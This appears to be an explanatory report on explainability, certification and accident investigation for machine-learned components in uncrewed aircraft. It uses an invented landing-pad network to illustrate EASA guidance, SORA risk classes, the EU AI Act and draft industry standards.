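# Explaining the decisions of machine-learned components in uncrewed aircraft: requirements, accident investigation and assurance

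## Why the reasons behind a drone's decisions matter for safety

An uncrewed aircraft system consists of an aircraft with no pilot on board, its ground station and the radio link between them. The aircraft alone is called a drone. Civil operators use drones to deliver parcels, survey crops and support emergency services. A remote pilot on the ground supervises the flight, though sometimes hardly at all. Engineers write much of the onboard software as explicit rules, but a growing part of it is made up of learned components, which are models fitted to data by machine learning. If a learned component contributes to a crash, an investigator cannot find a faulty rule by reading the source code, because the component's behaviour was learned from data rather than written as rules.

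An investigator needs an explanation, meaning information that lets a particular person understand how an output came about, or why it was that output and not another. A remote pilot needs an operational explanation within seconds, during the flight. Engineers, authorities and investigators need post-operational explanations, which come after the flight and can take weeks to produce. The 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists safety investigators among the people who require them.

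A safety investigation is an official inquiry that aims to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. A finding that "the network was wrong" is almost useless for that purpose. The manufacturer might need more training images taken at dusk, a better camera, or a lower wind limit, and investigators can tell which only if they know why the network made the error. The survey *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (2025) identifies the opacity of deep-learning decisions as one of the most pressing operational concerns for drones, because it makes their behaviour hard to predict and safety guarantees hard to certify.

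### Where the learned components sit

Gupta, Bayen and colleagues (2022) reported on a workshop of more than 60 engineering and policy experts in *Emerging Technology and Policy Co-Design Considerations for the Safe and Transparent Use*. They found automatic intervention throughout the control, navigation and perception software of small drones, including filtering out human inputs that might destabilise the aircraft. Not all of this automation uses machine learning, but learned components can appear at each stage.

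Machine learning is most obviously used for perception, where a network takes in camera images and outputs labels or positions for the objects in them. Detect-and-avoid software replaces a pilot's lookout by finding other aircraft and obstacles and changing course. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) notes in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that the latest collision-avoidance standards replaced an algorithm designed scenario by scenario with risk models developed through machine learning. Landing-site selection software uses images to assess whether the ground below is suitable and empty. A network may also be part of the inner control loop, the fast cycle of corrections that holds an aircraft steady. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) lists examples of inner-loop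 control, debris detection, vision-based landing and collision avoidance.

The structure of a drone's software affects how easily its decisions can be explained. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) surveys drones that follow instructions in ordinary language. It contrasts older designs, which have separate stages for mapping, planning and flight control, with newer ones in which a single network turns sensor data directly into flight commands. The older designs adapt poorly to changing surroundings but are easier to interpret. An engineer can record what passes from one stage to the next. A single network may have no separate value for "the pad is clear" that an engineer could log.

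### One decision, from camera to motor

The worked examples use an invented aircraft and accident. The aircraft is a four-rotor drone that delivers parcels to landing pads. Its camera takes 10 colour frames a second at 640 by 480 pixels. A network scores the chance that the pad is clear, and the drone descends after five successive scores of at least 0.95. The network does not change in service. In the accident, the drone descends onto an obstacle.

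A single frame holds 640 × 480 = 307,200 pixels with three colour values each, so 921,600 numbers enter the network. The network multiplies them by its weights (values set during training), adds up the products, passes the sums through simple functions and repeats this layer by layer until it produces a single score between 0 and 1. Conventional software handles the rest. A counter sends a descend command after five high scores in a row. The flight controller then compares the commanded rate of descent with the measured one and adjusts the speed of the four motors many times a second.

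Chen and colleagues formalise the difficulty at the start of this sequence by separating the true state of the world, *s*, from the observation, *o*, that the sensors supply. Whether the pad is clear is part of *s*, but the network receives only *o*, in which an obstacle the same colour as the pad may be barely visible.

The five-score rule looks like strong protection, and it is worth working out how strong. Suppose that the network gives an obstructed pad a score of 0.95 or more in one frame out of 20. If the errors were independent, five in a row would have a probability of 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. But the five frames span only 0.4 seconds, and they show very nearly the same scene. Whatever produced the first high score will probably produce the other four. In the worst case the errors coincide completely and the probability stays at one in 20. (The score of 0.95 is itself no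 guarantee of a 95% chance, unless someone has compared scores with outcomes.)

The crash alone does not prove that the network was at fault. The obstacle might have arrived after the fifth frame, or a fault later in the system might have sent the descend command without five high scores.

### How aviation traces software, and where a network breaks the chain

Investigators can trace how conventional airborne software came to behave as it did. The main standard, DO-178C, sorts software into levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety, and requires more evidence when the effects of failure are more serious. Its central practice is traceability, which the counter in the invented drone illustrates.

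The system requirement is that the drone shall begin its descent only after five successive scores of at least 0.95. Engineers refine this into high-level software requirements and then into low-level ones. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) cites the standard's definition of low-level requirements as those from which a programmer can write source code without further information. Here they would be something like starting a counter at zero, adding one for each score of 0.95 or more, resetting to zero for any lower score, and sending the descent command when the counter reaches five. The code is a few lines long, and each line can be traced to one of these requirements, as can the tests. For example, one test checks that five successive scores of 0.95 start the descent, and another checks that four scores of 0.95 followed by one of 0.94 do not.

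*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that, at level A, every system requirement must lead down through two layers of software requirements to code and tests, and every piece of code must lead back up to a requirement. Code with no requirement above it counts as a certification finding even if it works correctly. Testers also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the requirements-based tests have run. If all the tests supplied high scores, the line that returns the counter to zero would never run, and the coverage measurement would show that it had not been tested.

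The network's top-level requirement, that the score shall reach 0.95 only when the pad is clear, is easy to write, but it can't be traced down to the network's weights. Training adjusts the weights automatically, and Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to map their values to particular functions of the model. The program that runs the network does trace to a specification, but that specification describes multiplication and addition, so the same program could do an unrelated task, such as sorting photographs of cats, with different weights.

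Code coverage is more deceptive, because testers can still measure it even though it no longer shows how thorough their tests are. Dmitriev and colleagues cite work in which a single randomly chosen input achieved 100% code coverage. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. One picture of an empty pad would give the invented drone's network 100% coverage, even if testers never showed it an obstacle.

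Engineers have found ways to work around the missing trace, at least for less critical software. Dmitriev and colleagues treat the trained model as the low-level requirements. This is legitimate at level D because the standard sets no objectives for low-level requirements there, so nobody has to supply the trace. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) goes one level higher, to C, where those objectives do apply. It treats the trained networks as the software design, uses a test data set to show that the design meets its requirements, and omits structural coverage as unrepresentative. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) still gives level C as the highest level at which anyone has shown machine learning to be compatible with the conventional processes, and only for selected applications.

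A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that developers can trace a requirement to training data and test cases, but usually not to the elements of the model that meet it. They can therefore show that the network handles particular examples, but not that it handles every case the requirement covers.

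Researchers disagree about the source of the problem. Zietsman attributes it to non-determinism, the possibility that identical inputs give different outputs. That describes language models that sample their answers at random, but it fits a landing-pad network badly. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a trained model's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, and that it responds consistently to similar inputs. Their account seems to fit most drone components better: the behaviour is repeatable, but its logic comes from correlations in the data rather than from requirements that a person wrote. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, similarly argues that engineers may struggle to describe learned behaviour fully by passing requirements down from level to level, and that this behaviour is inseparable from the data and the learning process. EASA's answer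 is learning assurance, which consists of planned activities that build confidence by controlling the data, the training and the verification.

All of this assumes that the model does not change during operation. In most aviation proposals, developers train the network, freeze its weights and install it. With online learning, the weights keep changing during operation. The FAA calls the first kind "learned" AI and the second "learning" AI, and wants separate assurance methods for them. Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's warning that a learning system may adapt in ways that degrade performance and weaken its original safety profile. If the weights were frozen, an investigator should be able to reproduce the model's scores from the approved file and the recorded frames. If the model was learning online, the version running when the drone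 crashed may differ from the one the authority approved, and it may be lost unless the drone saved its weights.

### What is particular to drones

A learned component in an airliner would raise all of these problems. Drones add others, and the first is that no pilot is on board. A pilot on board can take over when the automation does something unexpected, and can describe afterwards what it did. A remote pilot knows only what the link delivered, and in the invented accident would have had less than half a second between the first high score and the descend command. Some operations will have even less supervision. In June EASA (2026) proposed guidance for "advanced automation", the highest of its AI levels, which includes operations where the human is remote or not present.

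Radio links also fail. Gupta and colleagues warn that a series of dropped command packets can make flight unstable, and that a crowded radio spectrum makes interference more likely. Conflicting inputs from the remote pilot and the onboard computer can also make flight unstable. An investigator therefore has to consider the link as a possible cause of the accident, but the same dropout may have removed the data needed to confirm it or rule it out.

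Delivery drones also fly low, among trees, wires and buildings, often below 400 feet. Gupta and colleagues saw a need for new concepts of operation for this layer of airspace. A quadrotor above a back garden has neither the time nor the empty sky that an airliner has in cruise, and there is no obvious limit to the variety of things that might be lying on a landing pad.

Weight and power are also limited. Chen and colleagues list running large models efficiently on limited hardware among the main obstacles to real use. Developers train a model on powerful computers and then move it to a small one, and Bezzecchi and colleagues caution that differences between the two can introduce subtle discrepancies. An explanation computed from the laboratory copy may therefore not exactly match how the model behaved in flight. Limited weight and power also discourage carrying backup equipment. Gupta and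 colleagues observe that nearly every system on a commercial or civil aircraft must have some backup, but on a small drone each extra computer or protected recorder reduces the parcel weight it can carry.

Finally, the drone may burn, sink or never be found, and any data stored only on board is lost with it. In a passage quoted by Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, the FAA calls small uncrewed aircraft "ideal vehicles" for gaining early experience with AI. That makes sense for limiting the danger to people. But the FAA also hopes to apply the lessons to other aircraft, which could be harder because some of the most instructive failures will happen on drones with little room to record them.

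### Situations beyond the training

*On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, by Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2024), is a roadmap paper from a UK research programme on autonomous systems, and grew out of a workshop in September 2021. It identifies a central difficulty in writing the specification for each type of system it covers. For drones, the difficulty is how to specify what the aircraft should do in situations beyond the limits of its training.

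Their example is the perched landing, in which an aircraft pitches up sharply to lose speed just before touchdown, as a bird does. Machine learning can let a drone learn new manoeuvres like this for uncertain, windy conditions. An engineer can specify the result, such as a touchdown within a certain distance and below a certain speed. But the drone learns the manoeuvre in training, so the engineer has no written description to check it against. If a gust is stronger than any in training, the specification also has to cover behaviour that nobody designed or tested. Abeywickrama and colleagues see similar uncertainty in parcel delivery over cities, where the wind changes over short distances and other drones enter and leave the area.

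One partial answer is to declare an operational design domain, the conditions (such as light, wind and terrain) in which the learned component is meant to work. The invented drone shows why a declaration is not enough. Its network scores every frame, including frames unlike any in its training set. It has no output for "outside the domain", so a score of 0.97 on a snow-covered pad looks the same as a score of 0.97 on a dry one.

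The roadmap paper sets out an agenda, reports no experiments and leaves its own question open. Its statement that no existing standard covered the learned systems then under development for drones needs updating, because EASA has since published guidance, though this is not yet a settled standard. Its recommendation that developers plan for "post-mortem explanations" after a crash when they design the system's architecture, rather than treat explainability as an afterthought, has aged well. Such planning seems necessary because the drone may not survive the accident.

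### "How was this computed?" and "why not something else?"

People who ask for an explanation of a network's output may want either of two things. Suppose that one of the five frames in the invented accident scored 0.97. An engineer who wants to know how the network computed that score can rerun the calculation and list every multiplication, provided that the frame and the weights survive. The list would be complete and accurate, but too long for anyone to read. Attribution methods shorten it by scoring how much each input, or each internal part of the model, contributed to the output. The shorter version is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model actually computed.

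An investigator more often wants to know why the score was 0.97 rather than below 0.95, where it would have reset the counter. Answering that means finding what would have produced the lower score. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of drone operators, distinguishes in much the same way between attribution, which highlights the critical inputs, and contrastive and counterfactual explanations, which offer alternatives. For the invented drone, an engineer might gradually brighten the obstacle in the recorded frame until the score falls below 0.95. If a slight brightening is enough, poor contrast is a possible cause that the manufacturer can test.

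What contributed to a decision is easily confused with what would have changed it. A heat map might show that the painted edge of the pad contributed most to the score, but this would not mean that hiding the edge would have lowered the score, or that the obstacle made no difference. EASA's definition of explainability concerns how an application "produces its results", which on its face means what contributed to them. Accident investigation relies on knowing what would have changed the decision, because an accident is a departure from what should have happened.

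The distinction hardly matters in conventional code, because the line that resets the counter to zero shows both how the software treats a score of 0.94 and what would have stopped the descent. A trained network has no single line that shows both, so an investigator has to establish the two answers separately, using different methods that can go wrong in different ways.

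## Finding which rules apply

The maker of a drone with a learned component first has to settle which country the drone will fly in, because that determines whose rules apply. The maker then has to settle how risky the operation is, which determines how closely the regulator examines the aircraft and whether it examines the software at all. The last things to settle are how much authority the component has and what its failure could cause, which determine how much evidence the component needs.

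The European Union has gone furthest in writing aviation rules for machine learning, but most of them are still drafts. Its binding drone rules cover the aircraft, the operator and the flight. An applicant can generally satisfy them with performance evidence, such as test results, without explaining individual outputs of a machine-learned component. Requirements for explanations appear mainly in proposals and guidance.

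### How risky the operation is

EU law sorts drone flights into three categories. In the open category, the drone weighs less than 25 kg, stays within the remote pilot's sight, normally flies below 120 metres and drops nothing, and the operator needs no authorisation. Most flights that exceed one of these limits fall into the specific category, where the operator usually needs an authorisation from the national aviation authority, based on a risk assessment. The certified category is for flights with risks close to those of crewed aviation, such as flights that carry passengers, and the aircraft needs a certificate. The invented drone delivers parcels beyond its pilot's sight, so it belongs in the specific category unless the risk assessment places it in the certified category.

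The usual method for that assessment is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), published by JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities that drafts common recommendations for drones. SORA is not itself binding, but the EU accepts it as a way to meet the binding duty to assess risk. The United Kingdom has used its own version since April 2025.

SORA version 2.5 starts with the drone's size and speed and the number of people beneath it. Suppose the invented drone is 2 metres across, cruises at 20 metres per second and crosses suburbs with fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre. Its ground risk class is 6. The operator could lower it to 4, with one point for showing that buildings shelter most of the people below and another for fitting a parachute that softens an impact. The operator then rates the risk of meeting other aircraft from a to d. If that risk is low (class b),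 the two ratings together give an assurance level of III on a scale from I to VI. Without the two reductions for shelter and the parachute, the level would be V.

In the EU, level V generally means that EASA has to certify the design, whereas at level III the national authority can rely much more on declarations and evidence from the operator and manufacturer. If fitting a parachute lowers the level from V to III, EASA's specialists may therefore not examine the network.

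This seems a poor guide to how much scrutiny the network needs. SORA's ground risk class reflects the chance that an out-of-control drone hits somebody along the route. In the invented accident, the drone stays under control and descends exactly where its software sends it, onto a pad where a customer may be standing. SORA has no objective specific to machine learning and does not require explanations, so an applicant who does only what SORA requires could get an authorisation without anyone asking why the network scores a pad as clear.

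### How much authority the learned component has

EASA grades AI by its relationship to the human who uses it. Its September 2026 conference paper describes four levels, and the manufacturer could move the pad network through all four by changing how the network's scores are used.

| EASA level | Role of the AI | The pad network at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user interaction and no link to a decision | The drone stores the scores for engineers to study later |
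| 1 | Helps a person to take in information or decide | The remote pilot sees the score and decides whether to descend |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | High scores start the descent, and the pilot can stop it |
| 3 | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time | High scores start the descent, and a person steps in only after an alert, or not at all |

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the latest draft guidance, describes how levels 2 and 3 are subdivided. At level 2A the system helps the user reach the user's own goal, while at 2B the human and the system share a goal and an understanding of the situation, much as two crew members would. At 3A a person safeguards the operation remotely and can step in when alerted, and at 3B no human is involved.

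As designed, the invented drone is at level 2A because five high scores start the descent without anyone's approval and the remote pilot can override it. That classification depends on the pilot being able to use the override. The pilot has no time to react before the drone starts down, but a descent from 30 metres at 2 metres per second lasts 15 seconds. That is long enough for a pilot watching a live picture from one drone, but probably not for a pilot watching 20 drones at once. The same aircraft with the same software could therefore be level 2 for one operator and effectively level 3 for another.

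EASA warns in its conference paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. An applicant who claims level 2 should expect to be asked how many aircraft each pilot supervises and how long the video takes to reach the pilot.

### What its failure could cause

EASA's draft guidance also gives each AI system an assurance level based on the damage its failure could do, because the level of authority alone does not determine how much evidence a component needs. For example, a network that chooses the order of deliveries could run without supervision and hurt nobody. According to mefby, the assurance level for airworthiness and air operations is the development assurance level already used for conventional systems, and higher levels require more in-depth evidence.

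The pad network fails dangerously when it gives an obstructed pad a high score. Landing on a bicycle would break both the drone and the bicycle, but landing on a small child could kill the child. The manufacturer can't use the bicycle as its reference case, and what it can honestly claim also depends on the drone's weight, its descent speed and the guards around its rotors.

The answer also determines whether the manufacturer can seek approval through the conventional software processes, which for machine learning currently stop at level C. If the safety assessment calls for level B, the manufacturer could add an independent rangefinder that blocks the descent when something stands on the pad, so that a wrong score no longer causes harm by itself. Alternatively, under the "net safety benefit" proposed in the draft guidance, mefby reports, an applicant who demonstrates that the AI makes operations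 safer overall could have the required assurance level lowered by one step. Certification has traditionally considered only what happens when a system fails, not the accidents it prevents. The reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failures, there would be a minimum level, and an EASA board would judge each case. It could bring a level B component down to C, but a new delivery service with few flights would struggle to demonstrate the benefit.

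### How the EU's AI Act reaches a drone

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is binding, but its treatment of aircraft is easy to misread. It imposes demanding duties on makers of "high-risk" AI, which includes AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. An annex lists the laws governing those products in two sections, A and B. The high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, but civil aviation is in Section B. That section's text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, expressly includes unmanned aircraft and their remote-control equipment.

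Almost none of the Act applies directly to Section B products. For these products, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, limits the Act to the article that classifies AI as high-risk, an article on testing in real-world conditions, and a closing group of articles that mostly amend other laws. Articles on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trial schemes, can also apply once aviation law has incorporated the Act's high-risk requirements. The maker of the invented drone could therefore have a high-risk AI system without being subject to the Act's duties for such systems.

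The duties reach aviation through Article 108, which amends the EU's main civil aviation regulation. When the European Commission writes aviation rules on AI safety components, the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account" (text from ai-act-law.eu). These requirements cover risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Article 108 binds the Commission, not the manufacturer, and "taken into account" leaves room to adapt the requirements to aviation. The transparency requirement is that users can interpret a system's output, which points towards operational explanations for a remote pilot. The record-keeping requirement may be more useful to an investigator.

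The 2026 amendments delayed some dates and brought others forward. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* lists a delay from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. This delay does not suspend Article 108. The amending regulation made that article and neighbouring articles apply from 27 July 2026, six days before the Act's general starting date. The Commission's duty is already in force, but the aviation rules that would apply it to manufacturers are not.

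The amendments also extended the duty to seven more articles of the civil aviation regulation, on subjects such as air operations and aerodromes. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* calls this a technical correction. The extension changes little for drones because the original Article 108 already covered the provisions on unmanned aircraft.

The new definition of a safety component matters more. It covers any component that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance does not qualify. The pad network is a safety component under either half of the definition. Describing it as a feature that speeds up deliveries would not change this, because a false high score can cause a drone to land on someone.

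### What EASA has proposed

EASA is preparing the aviation rules under project RMT.0742. *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* sets out a general framework for trustworthy AI, then guidance on complying with it, then changes to the rules for each branch of aviation. The regulations to be amended include the three that matter most to a drone maker, which cover drones as products, drone operations, and the airworthiness of drones that need certification.

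The first result, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, came out on 10 November 2025 for three months of consultation. It contains general specifications for data-driven AI, which includes the pad network, and covers levels 1 and 2. EASA presents it as a response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements and hopes to extend the framework later to branches of aviation that Article 108 did not name. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* explains that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework in the rules for each branch. EASA's September 2026 list of its recent AI publications includes the first proposal but not the second. Until the second proposal becomes law, the drone regulations contain no provision that applies the general specifications.

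NPA 2025-07 is not binding, but it shows that EASA is likely to require explanations as well as evidence of performance. EASA's conference paper lists transparency and explainability as one of the themes of its framework and adds that the level of explanation "should be fit for the safety and operational context". That phrase does not set a fixed level, so a manufacturer will have to justify the level it proposes.

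EASA's concept papers go into more technical detail. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers machine learning at levels 1 and 2. Proposed Issue 03, dated 3 June 2026, adds level 3 and two more kinds of AI, according to EASA's announcement of the consultation, which closed on 12 August. These are symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit store of facts and rules, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The second addition matters to drone makers because reinforcement learning is a natural way to teach an aircraft a manoeuvre such as the perched landing. Issue 02 already covered the pad network, which was trained on labelled pictures.

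Both issues call for explanations, but neither is law. The new draft, as quoted in mefby, states that it "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance".

EASA's concept papers have no legal force, but an applicant may still have to meet them. When EASA certifies an aircraft with a feature that its existing specifications do not cover, it can attach a special condition, an extra requirement that binds only that project. EASA's *AI Roadmap 2.0* (2023) reported that the agency was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects in this way. A manufacturer whose drone needs an EASA certificate should therefore ask early on which issue of the concept paper will apply, since a network trained under one set of expectations may be expensive to document under another.

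Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list detecting obstacles on a delivery pad among EASA's concrete uses of AI in aviation, along with detect-and-avoid. An applicant with a drone like the invented one would therefore be bringing EASA a familiar problem.

### The industry standard that is still a draft

Regulators usually leave the details of how to develop airborne software to industry standards, such as DO-178C. The intended counterpart for machine learning has two numbers, ED-324 and ARP6983, because EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, is writing it with SAE International, an engineering association based in the United States. They formed their joint committee in 2019.

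The standard had not been published by early December 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, the working group's web page, still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and a group meeting on 7 December. An earlier version of the page gave a target of 31 December 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides presented to the FAA in August 2025, gave June 2026. A project plan that depends on having the final text in January would be optimistic.

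Once published, the standard will be voluntary unless an authority accepts it as a way to comply with a rule or writes it into a special condition. Its title now refers to "development and assurance considerations" for systems built with machine learning, while an earlier title referred to products "implementing AI". Both describe a standard for the development process, which suggests that it will mainly call for evidence about how engineers built and checked the component. The working group is covering human factors, which would naturally include explanations for users, in a separate report that is also still a draft. The group's worked use cases and its analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning are not due until June 2027. An industry standard that covers a drone that learned to land by trial and error will probably come some time after one that covers the pad network.

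### The United States and the United Kingdom

In the United States, Part 107, the binding rule for small drones, covers aircraft under 55 pounds and requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver. Delivery companies have therefore relied on waivers and exemptions, usually together with an air carrier certificate. The FAA will have judged each waiver or exemption on its own evidence, so a competitor's approval is only a rough guide to what a new applicant will need.

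In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule for flights beyond visual line of sight. It would replace case-by-case permission with standing permits for lower-risk operations and certificates for higher-risk ones. Instead of getting a traditional type certificate, the manufacturer would declare that the aircraft met industry standards accepted by the FAA and support the declaration with tests. The manufacturer would have to provide evidence of performance, but would have no general duty to explain a learned component's outputs. The proposal is not binding and the final rule could differ considerably, so an applicant has to check whether a final rule has been published and when it takes effect before designing an aircraft around the 2025 text.

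The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles and a direction for future work but contains no requirements that applicants must meet, so it does not fill the gap. For now, an American maker of a pad network has fewer documents to read than a European one but knows less about what the authority will ask for.

The United Kingdom kept the EU's open, specific and certified categories when it left. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has published principles for AI that include transparency and explainability, but they are not binding. The CAA's consultation *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* proposes a special condition, which is the nearest thing to a requirement. The condition draws on EASA's framework, including explainability, because the existing certification specifications do not deal adequately with machine learning. However, it refers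 to the specifications for small aeroplanes, and a special condition binds only the projects to which the CAA applies it. For a delivery drone, the proposal indicates how the CAA thinks and is a reason to expect questions like EASA's.

### The same drone with nobody supervising it

Suppose the operator now removes the remote pilot and changes nothing else. The drone is still subject to drone law, because the EU's product rules define an unmanned aircraft as one that operates autonomously or under remote control without a pilot on board (European Union, 2025, consolidated text). The network is still a safety component, and its scores are just as reliable as before.

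The drone's AI level changes from 2A to 3A if a person at a control centre can still step in when alerted, or to 3B if nobody can. Under EU operating rules, an operation is autonomous only if the remote pilot is unable to intervene, which describes 3B but not 3A. EASA holds that autonomous flights can't take place in the open category but can in the specific category, where the authority can demand stronger evidence. The invented drone was already in the specific category, so it could stay there, but the operator would need an authorisation that covered the new arrangement.

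There is much less guidance for the drone's new level. NPA 2025-07 only goes up to level 2, so the only EASA document written for the new level is Proposed Issue 03, a consultation draft. The required assurance level may also rise. The manufacturer could argue that a pilot watching the drone would catch some wrong scores during the 15 seconds of descent. Without a pilot watching, a wrong score leads straight to a collision unless another device prevents it.

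For operations without continuous supervision, mefby describes two arrangements in the draft. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent system does the monitoring instead of a person. In the invented accident, the network's scores were high, so alerts that depended on low scores would not have gone off. The person at the control centre would not have known about the obstacle until the crash. An applicant who proposes level 3A therefore has to show that something other than the network's own confidence can trigger the alert.

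## Deciding who needs which explanation

EASA leaves the manufacturer, as applicant, to justify how much explanation a drone needs, so the manufacturer must turn "the system must be explainable" into testable requirements. That phrase doesn't specify who needs the explanation, for which decision or by when, so almost any heat map would satisfy it. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) argues for using a single set of categories to describe both the explanations an application requires and those a system can supply. For aviation, objectives EXP-01 to EXP-03 in EASA's 2024 concept paper are a workable starting point. They lead towards requirements of the form "this person, with this training, can make this decision correctly in this time, using this information".

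### The people and their needs

Under EXP-01, the applicant lists everyone other than end users who needs explanations at any stage of the system's life, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise. End users are the people who work with the system in operation, such as the remote pilot. EASA covers them under a separate objective, CO-01, so a team that works through only the EXP objectives could leave the pilot off its list.

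The entries on expertise need the most care. An investigator may know a great deal about propellers and flight recorders but nothing about neural networks. EASA expects applicants to write down what training they assume. Job titles can also mislead, because EASA counts maintenance engineers as operational users when they work with an AI tool, but maintenance staff as post-operational users when they analyse what an AI system did in flight.

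In EXP-02, the applicant describes each person's need. EASA expects these needs to support at least three goals: strengthening the link between inputs and outputs, detecting bias that remains after training, and checking that there is no unintended behaviour. For the pad network, the first goal might mean showing that the score falls when someone puts an object on the pad. A remaining bias might be that the network scores dark pads higher because nearly all of those in the training pictures were empty. A score of 0.96 for a picture with no pad in it would be unintended behaviour.

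These goals suit the engineer and the authority better than the investigator. EXP-02 covers needs that support development and learning assurance, whereas an investigator needs to find the cause of a particular crash. Elsewhere in the paper, EASA lists accident investigation among the reasons for explainability. The applicant should therefore document the investigator's need as well, even if a strict reading of the objective would not require it.

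### The whole model or one output

Under EXP-03, the applicant identifies and documents the methods that will meet these needs. For each need, the applicant has to choose between a "global" explanation, which describes how the network behaves across its inputs, and a "local" explanation, which covers one output, such as the score for one frame. EASA associates global explanations with development and post-operational work. It considers local explanations potentially useful to everybody, including end users, because they can be simpler.

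A true explanation can be useless to its reader if it is at the wrong level. Suppose that putting an object on the pad lowers the score in 99 out of 100 test pictures. The certifying authority will want to know that, but an investigator can't use it to explain the hundredth picture. Likewise, the authority can't use a complete account of the five frames before the crash to work out how often such frames will occur in service. The investigator will eventually need explanations at both levels, because a safety recommendation depends on whether the failure is likely to happen again.

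EASA treats learning assurance as a prerequisite for explainability. A good explanation of a network's scores can't make up for a lack of evidence that the network performs well.

### During the flight and after it

EASA separates operational explainability from "development & post-ops" explainability. It groups engineers, authorities and investigators under the second kind because they all want detail about the model's inner workings. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) interprets EASA's scheme as having three kinds of explainability, separating developers from the people who later govern and maintain the system.

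The three-way version is more practical for a drone. A design engineer can change the network and run it on as many new pictures as needed. An investigator has only what the drone saved or transmitted, so a method that works well for the engineer may be unusable after a crash.

EASA expects development and post-operational explanations at every AI level, and adjusts the objectives mainly by how much harm a failure could do. The need for operational explanations depends on the AI level. EASA sees no need for new ones where the AI only improves the information a person already receives. They are needed once the AI supports a decision, except at level 3B, where there is no user. EASA's example of level 3A is one person on the ground managing several drones, who needs enough information to override the system. If the operator of the invented drone removed the remote pilot completely, the operational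 requirements would no longer apply, but the development and post-operational ones would. The investigator would probably rely on those more, having no pilot to interview.

### Five attributes of an operational explanation

EASA proposes five attributes that make operational explainability something an assessor can examine: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity.

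An explanation is understandable if it is clear and unambiguous and helps the user carry out the task. "PAD 0.97" on the pilot's screen would be ambiguous, because the pilot could read it as a 97% chance that the pad is clear, even though nobody may have checked whether the score is an accurate probability. An explanation is relevant if the user can judge from it whether the decision was appropriate. A live picture of the pad is relevant, but a diagram of the network's most active layers is not.

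EASA wants the applicant to set the level of abstraction, meaning the amount of detail in an explanation, according to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's general trust in the system. Too much detail takes up attention in an emergency, and too little may leave the user unable to understand what is happening. EASA also observes that users who trust the system may accept less detail. This is probably true, but it is a poor design rule because a pilot who trusts the network too much most needs evidence that it may be wrong.

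Timeliness covers when an explanation arrives and the order of its parts. Some of the explanation can come before the flight. EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for what users learn in training and later use to interpret the system's behaviour. In flight, EASA wants users to have information before an action that affects the operation, and gives the example of telling a crew before an AI system lowers the undercarriage. It also accepts that a real-time explanation does not help when the situation is too urgent.

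This attribute can change the design of the aircraft. The invented drone, for example, starts its descent before any pilot could absorb an explanation. The manufacturer could make it hover for five seconds after the fifth high score while the pilot looks at the pad, which would use some battery charge on every delivery. Otherwise the manufacturer has to accept that the pilot will get the explanation during the descent.

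Validity is the hardest attribute to test. Under objective EXP-17, the applicant "should ensure the validity of the specified explanation", but EASA suggests no means of showing this, although it does for the other four attributes. An explanation can be invalid because it misreports what the network computed, which is a failure of faithfulness, or because it correctly reports a computation that is wrong about the world. For example, the screen may show "pad clear" when a child's bicycle is on the pad. The applicant needs a separate test for each kind of error.

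### What the 2025 and 2026 texts changed

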